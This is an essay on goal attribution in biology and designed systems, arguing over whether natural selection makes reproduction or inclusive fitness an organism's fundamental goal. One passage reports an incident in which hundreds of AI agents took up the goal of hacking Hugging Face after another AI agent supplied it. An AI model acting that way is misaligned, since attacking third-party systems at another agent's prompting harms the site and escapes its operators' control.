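# Fundamental goals in designed systems, and the Darwinian argument for reproduction as a goal

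## What it means for a system to have a fundamental goal

A goal is an outcome at which a system's activity aims. People have goals, and in everyday speech they ascribe goals to many other things. A bacterium swims towards food. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. A chess program plays to win, and an agent built on a language model (software that produces text and can also browse the web and fill in forms) books a flight for its user. A goal is *fundamental* if the system does not pursue it for the sake of some other goal. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these four systems has a fundamental goal, partly because they interpret the question differently.

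A well-known argument holds that the bacterium's fundamental goal must be to reproduce, and that food is only a means to that, because natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants. Biologists casually write this way. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, quotes D. A. Roff's remark that "the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce". The thermostat, the chess program and the flight agent were built, and they have no parents and ordinarily no offspring. So if selection gives the bacterium its fundamental goal, either these built systems lack one or something else has to supply it.

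All four systems tend towards a predictable end, but by different means. Without a map, the bacterium compares the current nutrient concentration with that of a moment ago and turns less often while the level is rising, which is enough to carry it towards the food. The thermostat compares a reading with a setting and switches a heater. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, shows how little that involves with an example in which the thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead. Each fall in temperature then triggers more cooling, so the device drives the room ever further from 20 degrees. A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies and picks the line with the best score. The flight agent works out its own steps from a request in plain English. Levine notes that when it books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

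### Goals, functions and means

Nobody has settled what makes it true that a system has a goal. Okasha points out that writers have classed a growing embryo, a foraging animal, a person writing an article and a running engine as goal-directed, and he suspects that these may share little beyond the reaction they provoke in human observers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that a measure shows only how well some formal model fits the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats whether AI systems pursue goals, and which ones, as open research problems. A weaker notion is the as-if goal, which an observer ascribes to a system because it predicts or explains the system's behaviour well, without claiming that the system literally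 has it. Few people would deny that a thermostat has a goal in this sense.

A function, unlike a goal, is what a part, trait or object is for, whether or not anything aims at it. Okasha notes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers do not do anything that could have an end point. Behaviour does, and its goal and function are often the same. If a bird dances to attract a mate, attracting a mate can be called either the dance's function or its goal. But the two can also differ, as in the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the animals follow the light, so the goal of the movement is a steady light level. Wright thought its function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, since the benefit is more likely something like avoiding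 predators, but agrees that the outcome a behaviour tracks need not be the outcome that selection favoured it for. An argument from natural selection to an organism's goals therefore has to connect the two outcomes.

A trait can have useful effects that are not its function. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that is not what noses are for. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) uses this example to illustrate one standard demand on a theory of function, that it distinguish a trait's function from its other useful effects. Another is that the theory leave room for malfunction. Some philosophers ground a trait's function in its history of selection. Others ground it in how the trait now helps keep the organism, and therefore the trait itself, going. The heart's pumping, for example, feeds the heart's own cells. For a thermostat, the obvious place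 to look is the purpose for which someone made it. A thermostat with a snapped wire still has the function of keeping the room at 20 degrees, which is why the owner can call it broken. It is much less clear whether it still has a *goal*.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the usual division between instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. The flight agent's goals form a chain. It opens an airline's website to find a fare, and finds a fare to book the flight. For the traveller, the booking is also instrumental, because she wants the flight in order to get to a wedding. The agent may have no information about the wedding. Whether its chain ends at the booking depends on whose reasons we follow, so "fundamental" can have several meanings here.

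### Three readings of "fundamental"

On the weakest reading, a goal is fundamental if it is not a means to anything else. A system could have several unrelated fundamental goals.

A stronger reading requires a single goal that all the others serve. Evolutionary biologists who treat an organism as an agent usually have this in mind. They suppose that finding food, keeping warm and mating all contribute to one overarching goal, fitness. Okasha calls this condition "unity of purpose" and stresses that whether an organism meets it is an empirical question. An organism whose traits had evolved to serve conflicting ends would not meet it, even though each trait would still have a function.

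On the remaining reading, the goal must belong to the system itself, and not merely to whoever made or uses it. In Plato's account of nature, living things are the work of a divine craftsman and the good they aim at lies outside them, whereas Aristotle held that an organism's end is inherent in the organism. Levine describes "an old reflex" of attributing software's goals entirely to the human operator. He thinks the reflex is right for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents. He cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, had supplied it. The incident is good evidence that a program's goal need not come from a person, but weaker evidence that the goal was the agents' own, because they still received it from another program.

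This last reading is easily confused with the first, and moral philosophers have warned against a similar mistake. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) separates the question of whether something is good as an end or as a means from the question of whether its goodness is intrinsic or extrinsic. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives the example of a memento, which people treasure for its own sake, yet they do so because of its connection to someone they care about. Similarly, a goal might be the last link in a system's chain and still owe its place there to something outside the system.

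A chess program whose only aim is to win shows how far the answers can diverge. Inside the program, capturing a queen matters only because it makes checkmate more likely, and checkmate serves no further aim. (It does serve one for the company that sells the program, but that aim is the company's.) So winning is fundamental on the first reading, and also on the second, since everything else the program works towards serves it. On the reading that requires the system to own its goal, the case for calling winning fundamental looks weak. Game-playing programs have an explicit measure of success set by their creator, as Menezes (2016) observes of designed systems generally in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. If a programmer flipped the sign of the final score, the same search would play to lose, and nothing in the program would detect an error.

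Now suppose the company releases a version for beginners that also gives credit for moves a human opponent would make, and trades this off against winning. Winning still passes the first test, because it is not a means to anything else. It fails the second, because playing like a human does not serve winning and often interferes with it.

Calling a high total score this program's goal does not show that it has only one. Menezes works with a toy program that solves a sliding-block puzzle. Its score is 100 − *n* for a grid in the right order and −*n* for any other grid, where *n* is the number of steps so far, so a two-step solution earns 98. The formula rewards both order and brevity, and neither is for the sake of the other. Anyone can add up a jumble of aims in this way and call the sum the goal. For the second reading to mean anything, it must be about how the system's goals relate to each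 other, and a formula that somebody can write down afterwards does not establish how they relate.

### Natural selection in three conditions

The Darwinian argument needs a definition of natural selection that does not already mention goals. The standard one comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. Heritable fitness means that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. While these three principles hold, the population will change.

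*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that the wording of the third principle is slightly off. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. So the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. Lewontin's later version (1980) requires only that offspring resemble their parents. The three conditions are then variation, heredity and a difference in fitness.

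None of this requires a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use, where one strain simply divides faster. Godfrey-Smith works through a case of this kind. Every cell of type A splits in two after one day, and every cell of type B after two days. If *l*(*x*) is the chance that a cell reaches age *x* and *m*(*x*) is the number of offspring it has at that age, then the type's daily growth factor λ is the solution of

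1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*), with the sum running over all ages *x*.

For A this reduces to 2/λ = 1, so λ = 2. For B it reduces to 2/λ² = 1, so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Each cell of either type has exactly two offspring, yet the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.41 a day, or 32 over ten days. Fitness here is the rate of increase, which the number of offspring per cell doesn't measure.

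Reproduction, however, is essential. If a disease kills more of one type than another before any have reproduced, the population's makeup changes, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to regard this culling as only part of the process.

The three conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. He reported experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules, in a mixture that held the chemical building blocks and an enzyme to copy them. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. This is strong selection among molecules to which hardly anyone would ascribe literal goals. The conditions concern only rates and resemblances, so getting from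 "selection shaped this" to "this has a goal" takes at least one more premise, and most of the dispute is about that premise. The conditions also do not distinguish between natural selection and a breeder's choices, so they do not rule out that some manufactured things might meet them.

### Built things and trained things

Philosophers usually define an artefact as an object that someone intentionally makes for a purpose by modifying materials, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle. Wood shavings are not artefacts because the carver did not intend to produce them. A stick thrown for a dog is not one because nobody modified it, and scraps of paper torn up for no reason are not because they serve no purpose. Some cases are unclear, such as a garden path that forms because people keep walking the same line, or seedless grapes, which are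 products of both biology and cultivation. Philosophers count software as a candidate even though it is abstract, and a chess program fits the definition well enough. The definition requires the maker to have a purpose in mind, but it does not settle whether that gives the object a goal. In this report, "designed system" means an object that agents made for a purpose, whether they wrote its workings by hand or had it learn them.

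The flight agent belongs to the learned kind. At its core is a neural network, a very long formula with a huge number of adjustable values that are set by training. A language model is first trained to predict text. The network reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In Levine's terms, the average loss equals a measure of the distance between the model's distribution over texts and that of human writing, plus a constant that the model cannot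 affect. To make an agent, developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a rule scores the actions with a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Levine cautions that the reward often does not become the agent's goal, especially when the agent meets conditions unlike those of its training.

Menezes distinguishes sharply between evolved and designed systems. He holds that things that evolve have persistence as their ultimate goal, and that neural networks "do not have the fundamental goal of persistence", however intricate the structures that training produces in them. This treats two separate questions as one. The first is whether natural selection gives organisms a fundamental goal, and if so, in what sense of "goal". The second is whether a built object could get one from something other than selection, such as its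 maker's intention, its self-maintenance, its internal organisation or its training. The answer to the first constrains the answer to the second. If selection gives a bacterium only an as-if goal, it gives the bacterium no better claim to a fundamental goal than a thermostat has. If organisms have fundamental goals because of some feature that selection happened to produce in them, a built object with the same feature might have one too without having evolved.

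## The argument that natural selection makes reproduction the goal of organisms

Roff's remark that the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce compresses a longer argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Organisms are products of cumulative natural selection.
2. Selection keeps the variants that leave more descendants.
3. So an organism's traits come to be organised around leaving descendants.
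4. What all of an organism's traits are organised around is its fundamental goal.

The conclusion is that an organism's fundamental goal is to leave descendants. Premises 1 to 3 are biological. Few biologists would dispute the first two, although premise 2 will need rewording to account for kinship. Premise 3 does not follow from them automatically, and biologists still argue about when it holds. Premise 4 is a philosophical claim about what counts as a goal, so someone could know everything about how an organism's traits evolved and still reject it.

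It matters that the selection is cumulative. When a resistant RNA molecule takes over one of Spiegelman's mixtures, selection has occurred, but it has not organised anything around a goal. An eye or a courtship dance takes a long series of improvements. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) retells the geneticist Ronald Fisher's argument that most of these improvements must be small. If someone who knows nothing about microscopes gives the focusing knob a tiny random turn, the image has about a 50% chance of getting sharper. A large turn is less likely to help, because even in the right direction it may overshoot. A mutation that affects many aspects of an organism is like turning many knobs at once, which makes a large change even less likely to help. Later work suggests that the early steps, far from the optimum, can be much larger than Fisher thought. Birch adds that improvement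 has to be judged by some standard, so the Darwinian argument needs to identify one.

### What selection improves

Fisher's standard was the individual's fitness. He supported it with what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the increase in average fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Suppose that half the cells in a population leave 0.8 offspring each on average, the other half leave 1.2, and offspring are exact copies of their parents. Average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. In the next generation the two types make up 40% and 60% of the population, so average fitness is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.04, an increase equal to the variance. Since a variance is never negative, selection by itself never lowers average fitness.

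Other things can lower average fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours. Selfishness spreads, everyone ends up with more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls. If the fitter cells in the example did better because they were selfish, and the spread of selfishness then reduced every cell's offspring by 0.1, the average would end at 0.94. Population geneticists came to regard such cases as refuting Fisher's theorem, until George Price worked through the derivation and showed that it covers only selection's direct contribution. Price was disappointed that it covered so little, but Gardner thinks this is why it matters. The assumption that individuals strive to maximise their own fitness correctly predicts that selfishness will spread, whereas the assumption that they act for the good of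 the species predicts the opposite.

Gardner also separates purpose from perfection. Premise 3 requires only that traits be organised around leaving descendants, and they may do the job badly.

### Why biologists write about organisms as agents

Female rats kill their malformed pups. In Okasha's example, biologists explain this by saying that the mother knows the pups will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. Killing them can serve the goal of reproduction if that goal is measured by the number of surviving offspring she has over her lifetime, because milk that goes to a doomed pup is not available for a healthy one.

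This explanation does not require the rat to reason. Biologists distinguish a proximate explanation, which describes the mechanisms that produce a behaviour, from an ultimate explanation, which describes why selection favoured it. "She doesn't want to waste resources" is an ultimate explanation in psychological language. It means that mothers who behaved this way in the past left more surviving young. Biologists also say that worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers, want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true.

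Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a response to Okasha's 2018 book on the subject, argues for keeping the psychology because biologists need it to make predictions. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give the example of predicting how many eggs a bird should lay each year. A researcher works out the best number, and Gardner argues that "best" has no meaning until someone specifies an agent and a goal. The researcher need not believe that any real bird lays the best number. Gardner compares agency to other useful fictions. For example, biologists who study cycles in rabbit numbers often treat population size as a complex number, although its imaginary part doesn't correspond to any rabbits.

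Okasha defends the practice on other grounds. Functions belong to traits and goals to whole organisms, so saying that the rat wants surviving young implies that her foraging, mating and infanticide have unity of purpose. This condition makes premise 3 more precise by requiring that the traits evolved *because* they contributed to a single overall goal. He argues that treating an organism as an agent will mislead the biologist if its traits did not evolve for that reason.

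### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

Premise 2 refers to descendants, but an animal can also pass on its genes by helping relatives to breed. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours this. Let *c* be the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* the number the relative gains. Let *r* be their relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity that is 1 between clones and 0 between random members of the population. Selection favours helping if

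*rb* > *c*.

For full siblings *r* is 0.5. If the helper has one fewer offspring and the sibling has three more, then *rb* = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and helping spreads. For half-siblings *r* is 0.25, so *rb* is only 0.75 and helping does not spread. Helping full siblings spreads because it increases the expected number of copies of a rare gene for helping. Each of the helper's own offspring has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, and each offspring of a full sibling has a 1/4 chance of carrying it. The helper therefore loses half a copy on average and gains 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 of one.

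Hamilton called the corresponding measure of an individual's success *inclusive fitness*. It starts from the individual's own offspring, leaves out the effects of its particular neighbours' help or harm, and adds its own effects on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, use full siblings to show why the help received must be left out. If *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, a helper's own brood changes on average by 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, because its siblings tend to help too. Adding the helper's effect on its siblings, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, gives +0.5, which wrongly predicts that helping will spread because it counts the extra offspring twice, once for the helper and once for the parent. Hamilton's rule compares 0.75 with 1 and correctly predicts that helping will decline.

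Wild and West are replying to Fromhage and colleagues, who would replace inclusive fitness with a "folk" version that still counts the help an organism receives. Fromhage's group correct for the double counting by asking what would have happened if the individual had not acted. Wild and West show that, in a model of animals leaving their birthplace, this correction gives the same answer as inclusive fitness. They also argue that for selection to lead organisms to maximise a quantity, selection must favour genes that increase it and the organisms must control it. The requirement of control makes inclusive fitness resemble a goal. A rat can affect how much she helps her sisters but cannot determine how much they help her.

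The Darwinian argument therefore needs to refer to "inclusive fitness" rather than "leaving descendants". For most organisms the difference is small, because most of their inclusive fitness comes from their own offspring.

### Grafen's attempt at a proof

Even with the right measure, premise 3 needs a reason to expect selection to build organisms that look as if they maximise it. Alan Grafen has tried to supply a mathematical one. *The formal darwinism project in outline* describes the task as linking two kinds of mathematics. Equations of motion describe how a population changes under selection. An optimisation program describes an individual choosing the available option that scores highest on some quantity. A general proof would show that after a population has evolved according to the equations of motion, its members look as if they had solved the optimisation problem. Grafen stresses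 that biologists who speak of fitness maximisation do not mean that some quantity keeps rising as the population evolves. Each of the selfish cells, for example, can look like a maximiser while the average falls.

Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to the project's aims. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, is more critical. He concentrates on cases where a trait's success depends on how common it is, and points out that average fitness typically does not reach a maximum in them. Grafen can accept this, but Sarkar also finds it implausible that *any* quantity closely related to fitness is at a maximum in these cases, which directly threatens the project. According to Wilson's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha's 2018 book concluded that no theoretical result justifies the general claim that selection maximises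 fitness, and that the case for it has to rest on evidence. A later paper in Grafen's own project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extends the framework to changing environments and fluctuating populations. It proves a version of Fisher's theorem but does not give an explicit result about maximisation.

A further difficulty is that inclusive fitness assumes that the effects of different individuals' acts add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches, it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each. Levin and Grafen accept that this prevents a fully general result and adopt Birch's way round it. Birch's example is an alarm call that reveals the caller to predators and so leaves it less able to benefit from other animals' calls. If a mutant's probability of calling is only 0.01 higher than normal, the direct effects on the caller and its neighbours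 are proportional to 0.01. The non-additive effect occurs only when a neighbour has the same slight difference, so it is proportional to 0.01² = 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. If complex adaptations arise through small steps, as Fisher and Hamilton thought, inclusive fitness is a workable standard of improvement for premise 3.

But Birch doubts that selection reliably brings organisms close to the optimum. A changeable environment, chance or the genetics of the trait can stall improvement or prevent it from starting. Eyes and wings are good evidence that improvements have accumulated in many lineages, but they don't guarantee that every trait of an organism arose that way. Premise 3 is best read as a generalisation with exceptions.

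### Why the claim covers only most organisms

A sterile termite worker is an obvious counterexample to the claim that every organism's goal is to reproduce, but not to the claim that the goal is inclusive fitness, because a worker that helps the queen breed passes on copies of its own genes. Wild and West still find that a queen does better than a worker. In their simplest model, a queen with one helper produces *f* offspring, and the helper, related to her by 0.5, gains the equivalent of 0.5*f*. If the two swapped roles, the helper would gain *f*. So a worker is at most doing the best it can in its role. For colonies of more than a million, Wild and West put a worker's inclusive fitness at less than 0.0001% of the queen's.

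Mules, the offspring of male donkeys and mares, are another exception. They are nearly always sterile, but unlike the termite's sterility, theirs is not an adaptation for helping others. Selection shaped horses and donkeys but not mules, which have no lineage of their own, so premise 1 is true only of the mule's ancestors. One could say that the mule inherits a goal it cannot reach, much as a broken thermostat keeps its function, or that it has no such goal. The Darwinian argument does not settle this, because it covers only organisms that belong to a lineage of their own.

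Genes that spread at the organism's expense create a more serious problem. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y. These males make far fewer working sperm, but all of them carry the X. The trait evolved because it benefits the chromosome, although the fly's mating behaviour and most of its other traits benefit the fly. Some flowering plants cannot make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Mitochondria are usually inherited only through the female line, so pollen does not help them spread. Parasites can also divide an organism's purposes. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep, the fluke's next host, may eat it.

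Okasha says biologists can usually ignore such conflicts because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. For example, each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg, so a gene has little opportunity to spread except by helping the whole animal to breed. Levin and Grafen use an older metaphor, the "parliament of the genes", for the majority of genes, which together benefit from suppressing those that spread at the animal's expense.

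Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree in both people and organisms, so biologists cannot use it to decide when to stop treating an organism as an agent. He asks why they shouldn't say that the plant *tolerates* its mitochondrial genes, as people tolerate plenty in themselves that works against their goals. He is right that unity of purpose comes in degrees. But if biologists may say "tolerates" whenever a trait lowers fitness, then no trait could count against the claim that the organism's goal is fitness, and premise 3 would no longer be empirical.

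### Is survival a rival goal?

Survival and reproduction can conflict, although biologists often present them together as the organism's single overall goal. Pacific salmon, for example, stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die, which would be a failure if their traits were organised around survival.

The growth formula from Godfrey-Smith's dividing cells shows how much survival is worth to selection. Imagine a type that has 3 offspring every year from the age of one and never dies. Assume that all the offspring live to breed. Then

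1 = 3(λ⁻¹ + λ⁻² + λ⁻³ + …) = 3/(λ − 1),

so λ = 4, meaning that the type quadruples each year. A second type has 5 offspring at the age of one and then dies, so its λ is 5. In ten years the second type gains on the immortal one by a factor of (5/4)¹⁰, or about 9. Immortality is worth exactly one extra offspring here, since a type that had 4 and died would keep pace. If only one in a hundred young lived to breed, immortality would be worth a hundred extra offspring, and selection would favour much more cautious adults. In both cases the value of staying alive comes entirely from the offspring that it makes possible.

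Life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies such trade-offs, generalises this. *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects* describes it as treating development, fecundity and survival as costly investments, with fitness as their "common currency". So survival is a means as far as selection is concerned. (Philosophers who derive goals from self-production rank it higher, but they do not rely on selection.)

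Menezes proposes a different rival goal. He regards persistence as the ultimate goal of evolved things, but he means the persistence of the species, not of the individual organism. Gardner's selfish population counts against this view, because selection there favours a trait that leaves the population worse off. Menezes also describes the goal as self-replicating machines carrying information forward. That is closer to what selection favours, but it is hard to distinguish from premise 2, that some variants leave more copies than others.

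### From organised traits to a goal

Suppose that every trait of some rat evolved because it contributed to her inclusive fitness. By premise 4, inclusive fitness would then be her fundamental goal. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* takes this step quickly, identifying the top-level goal of all organisms with an "inherited drive for fitness". But a drive operates inside an animal, and premises 1 to 3 do not require one. They establish only how and why the rat's traits fit together.

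A defender of premise 4 could reply that fitting together in this way is all it takes to have a goal. Biologists and philosophers who write about organisms as agents mostly claim less. Okasha holds that unity of purpose is a real pattern in nature, which a list of the functions of separate traits would miss, but he describes the organism only as "akin to" an agent. Gardner's position is less clear. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* counts defenders of an evolutionary design principle like his among "Darwinian teleological realists", who take natural purposes to be real. But in 2019 he defended the agent concept on the grounds that it is useful, and that would not make the rat's goal literal, just as it would not make the imaginary part of the rabbit population literal.

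Premise 4 also implies that some unlikely things have goals. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* recommends asking what a single selfish gene is trying to do. Gardner regards a gene, by which he means a particular scrap of DNA, as a miniature organism with its own agenda. He also says that when a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, biologists may see either a cell maximising its inclusive fitness or a body responding to infection, because both views yield the same predictions. These descriptions can coexist as ways of making predictions, but taken literally they imply that the sperm-killing X chromosome has a fundamental goal in the same sense as the rat.

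Anyone who doesn't accept this can still treat inclusive fitness as an as-if goal. The argument then works quite well if "fundamental" means a single goal that all the others serve, at least for organisms with little internal conflict. But it leaves open whether the rat herself aims at descendants, or only at food, warmth and mates, which helped her ancestors leave descendants.

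## Whether organisms aim at reproduction or at things that once led to it

Premise 4 treats whatever an organism's traits are organised around as its fundamental goal. The rat's habits spread by giving her ancestors more descendants, so on this premise she aims at having descendants. This inference moves from why she has a habit to what the habit is directed at. We can test it with cases where the outcome a behaviour tracks and the benefit selection favoured it for no longer occur together.

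### Light, predators and kinship

Wright's plankton look like such a case, because their daily movement follows the light while its benefit is probably safety from predators. But Okasha points out a limit to such examples. Foraging leads to food, and food leads to pups. If selection favoured foraging because of the pups, it also favoured it because of the food, since the food is how foragers came to have more pups. Either outcome can be called the function of foraging, and the choice between them is partly a convention. So a defender of the Darwinian argument can always choose as the function whichever outcome is also the goal, and say that the two coincide. Goal and function clearly differ only when the outcome the animal follows accompanies the benefit without causing it. The plankton may not meet this condition, because many fish hunt by sight and dim water may itself keep plankton safe.

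Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe a clearer case. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favours avoiding incest. People seem to manage this partly by losing sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first years. Among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, growing up together was a reliable sign of kinship. On Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy, and later showed little sexual interest in each other. They lost suitable partners without avoiding any inbreeding, because a shared childhood suppresses sexual interest even between people who are unrelated.

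If we cannot infer "aims at preventing inbreeding" from "selected because it prevented inbreeding", the larger inference to "aims at reproduction" needs independent support.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (2015) generalise the point: "Organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers." Past selection kept the nervous system designs that best promoted their own spread. These designs turn information into behaviour in a fixed way, whether or not the result still helps anyone reproduce.

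Their 1990 paper suggests why premise 4 seems so natural. Some animals contain mechanisms that really do seek goals, using feedback to act until the world matches a state the animal represents internally. Evolution also involves feedback, because a design's effect on reproduction changes how common the design becomes. People confuse the two processes because they look alike, and so credit the organism with evolution's "goal". But the first process steers an animal during its life, while the second changes the makeup of a population over generations.

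Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues against the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons answers that this would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which could not choose a move. He concludes that fitness maximising is "instantiated nowhere", since it is not in the organism's design and there was no designer.

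The analogy does not establish Symons's conclusion. Working chess programs do contain a definition of winning, along with much other machinery for searching and judging positions. An organism could likewise have reproduction as its top-level goal and specialised mechanisms for everything else. Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that no device could work out in every situation what will maximise its fitness in the long run. That seems right, but it rules out only a perfect maximiser. A chess program aims to win even though it cannot calculate the best move in most positions. Whether organisms contain a reproductive goal is therefore an empirical question.

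An opposing reply is that "executing" and "pursuing" are compatible, since a chess program pursues a win by executing instructions. This is correct, so the slogan needs a sharper contrast, based on what the instructions depend on. A chess program uses its score for winning to pick a move, which is why flipping the score's sign would make it play to lose. Nothing in the rat seems to play this role for descendants. If her mate is sterile, she can't detect it and carries on mating, even though the next generation will contain none of her pups.

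### Sugar, tobacco and contraception

The best-known evidence comes from humans, whose surroundings have changed faster than natural selection could adapt them. The taste for sugar helped our ancestors find scarce calories, but now it leads many people to eat too much. Symons calls this taste an adaptation whether or not it is currently adaptive, because the word refers to how the taste arose. He suggests that we may learn more about the design of human appetite from fast food than from the diets of hunter-gatherers.

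Symons also cites Robert Bailey's observations of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously damaged their health. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two and walked back, all to get enough to smoke for twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden reproductive benefit in this behavior, since the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. Anyone who thinks people strive for fitness would have to look for one.

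Sugar and tobacco are weaker evidence than they look, though, because failing to reach a goal does not show that someone lacks it. A person can sincerely want to stay healthy and still eat badly, through ignorance or weakness of will, and someone seeking reproductive fitness might go wrong in the same ways.

Contraception is harder to explain away, because people knowingly use it to prevent pregnancy. Symons observes that people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could. Tooby and Cosmides point out that many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to contribute, even though donating offers a high probability of offspring. In a range of wealthy countries, those who can afford more children choose to have fewer. An essay in Discover also cites celibacy and the adoption of unrelated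 children.

A defender of reproduction as a goal might say that parents of small families invest more in each child and so have more grandchildren. That could be true of some families, but it would need evidence. It also doesn't answer the comparison with sperm banks, where a man could have children without raising any of them.

A better defence is that many people want children for their own sake. For these people, having a child is a literal goal, and it may be fundamental on the weakest reading. But a couple who want only two children are not aiming at as many descendants as possible. Their other goals don't all serve this one either. They may put off a second child for a career, which would make little sense if the career mattered only as a means to having children. So contraception counts strongly against the view that human goals form a hierarchy with reproduction at the top, but it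 does not show that nobody aims to reproduce.

People's use of contraception is also weak evidence about the goals of rats, which cannot choose contraception and, as far as anyone knows, don't know that mating leads to pups. For most species, the argument has to rest on the mechanisms themselves, which get the animal fed and mated without it needing to represent descendants.

Some researchers have instead tried to infer the goal from the results, by showing how often human behaviour does increase reproduction. Symons answers this well with the example of people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks. They probably have more children, on average, than people who don't, but nobody would infer that they step aside in order to have children, or that the brain contains a truck detector. He makes a similar point about Napoleon Chagnon's finding that Yanomamo men who had killed had more offspring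 than other men of the same age. Very different psychological mechanisms could produce that correlation, so we cannot infer from it what the men wanted.

### Vicarious selectors

If animals do not aim at reproduction, something else must explain why their behaviour so often leads to it. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed that organisms contain *vicarious selectors*, internal checks that reject harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the animal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a poisonous berry that tastes bitter. Without a sense of taste, animals that ate the berries would die, and selection would favour those that happened to avoid them. An animal that can taste the bitterness spits the berry out and survives.

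Learning extends this to situations that no ancestor met. Richerson and Boyd explain that selection has shaped what animals find rewarding and punishing, so trial and error normally favours behaviour that helps them to survive and reproduce (quoted in Callebaut and Riedl 1997, the preface to an issue of *Evolution and Cognition* in Campbell's memory). The rules of learning thus select among behaviours as a proxy for natural selection. Campbell's editors in the same issue say that such processes "short-cut selection by the life and death of genetic variants".

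Campbell thought of the selectors as a nested hierarchy. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn after contact. An animal that can recognise a thorn bush and anticipate the pain need not touch it, so the later, more abstract selector saves it from relying on the older one. Natural selection can also adjust a selector to circumstances. Symons reports Margie Profet's hypothesis that sickness in early pregnancy is such an adjustment, making bitter and pungent foods more repellent while the embryo's organs are forming and toxins would do most harm.

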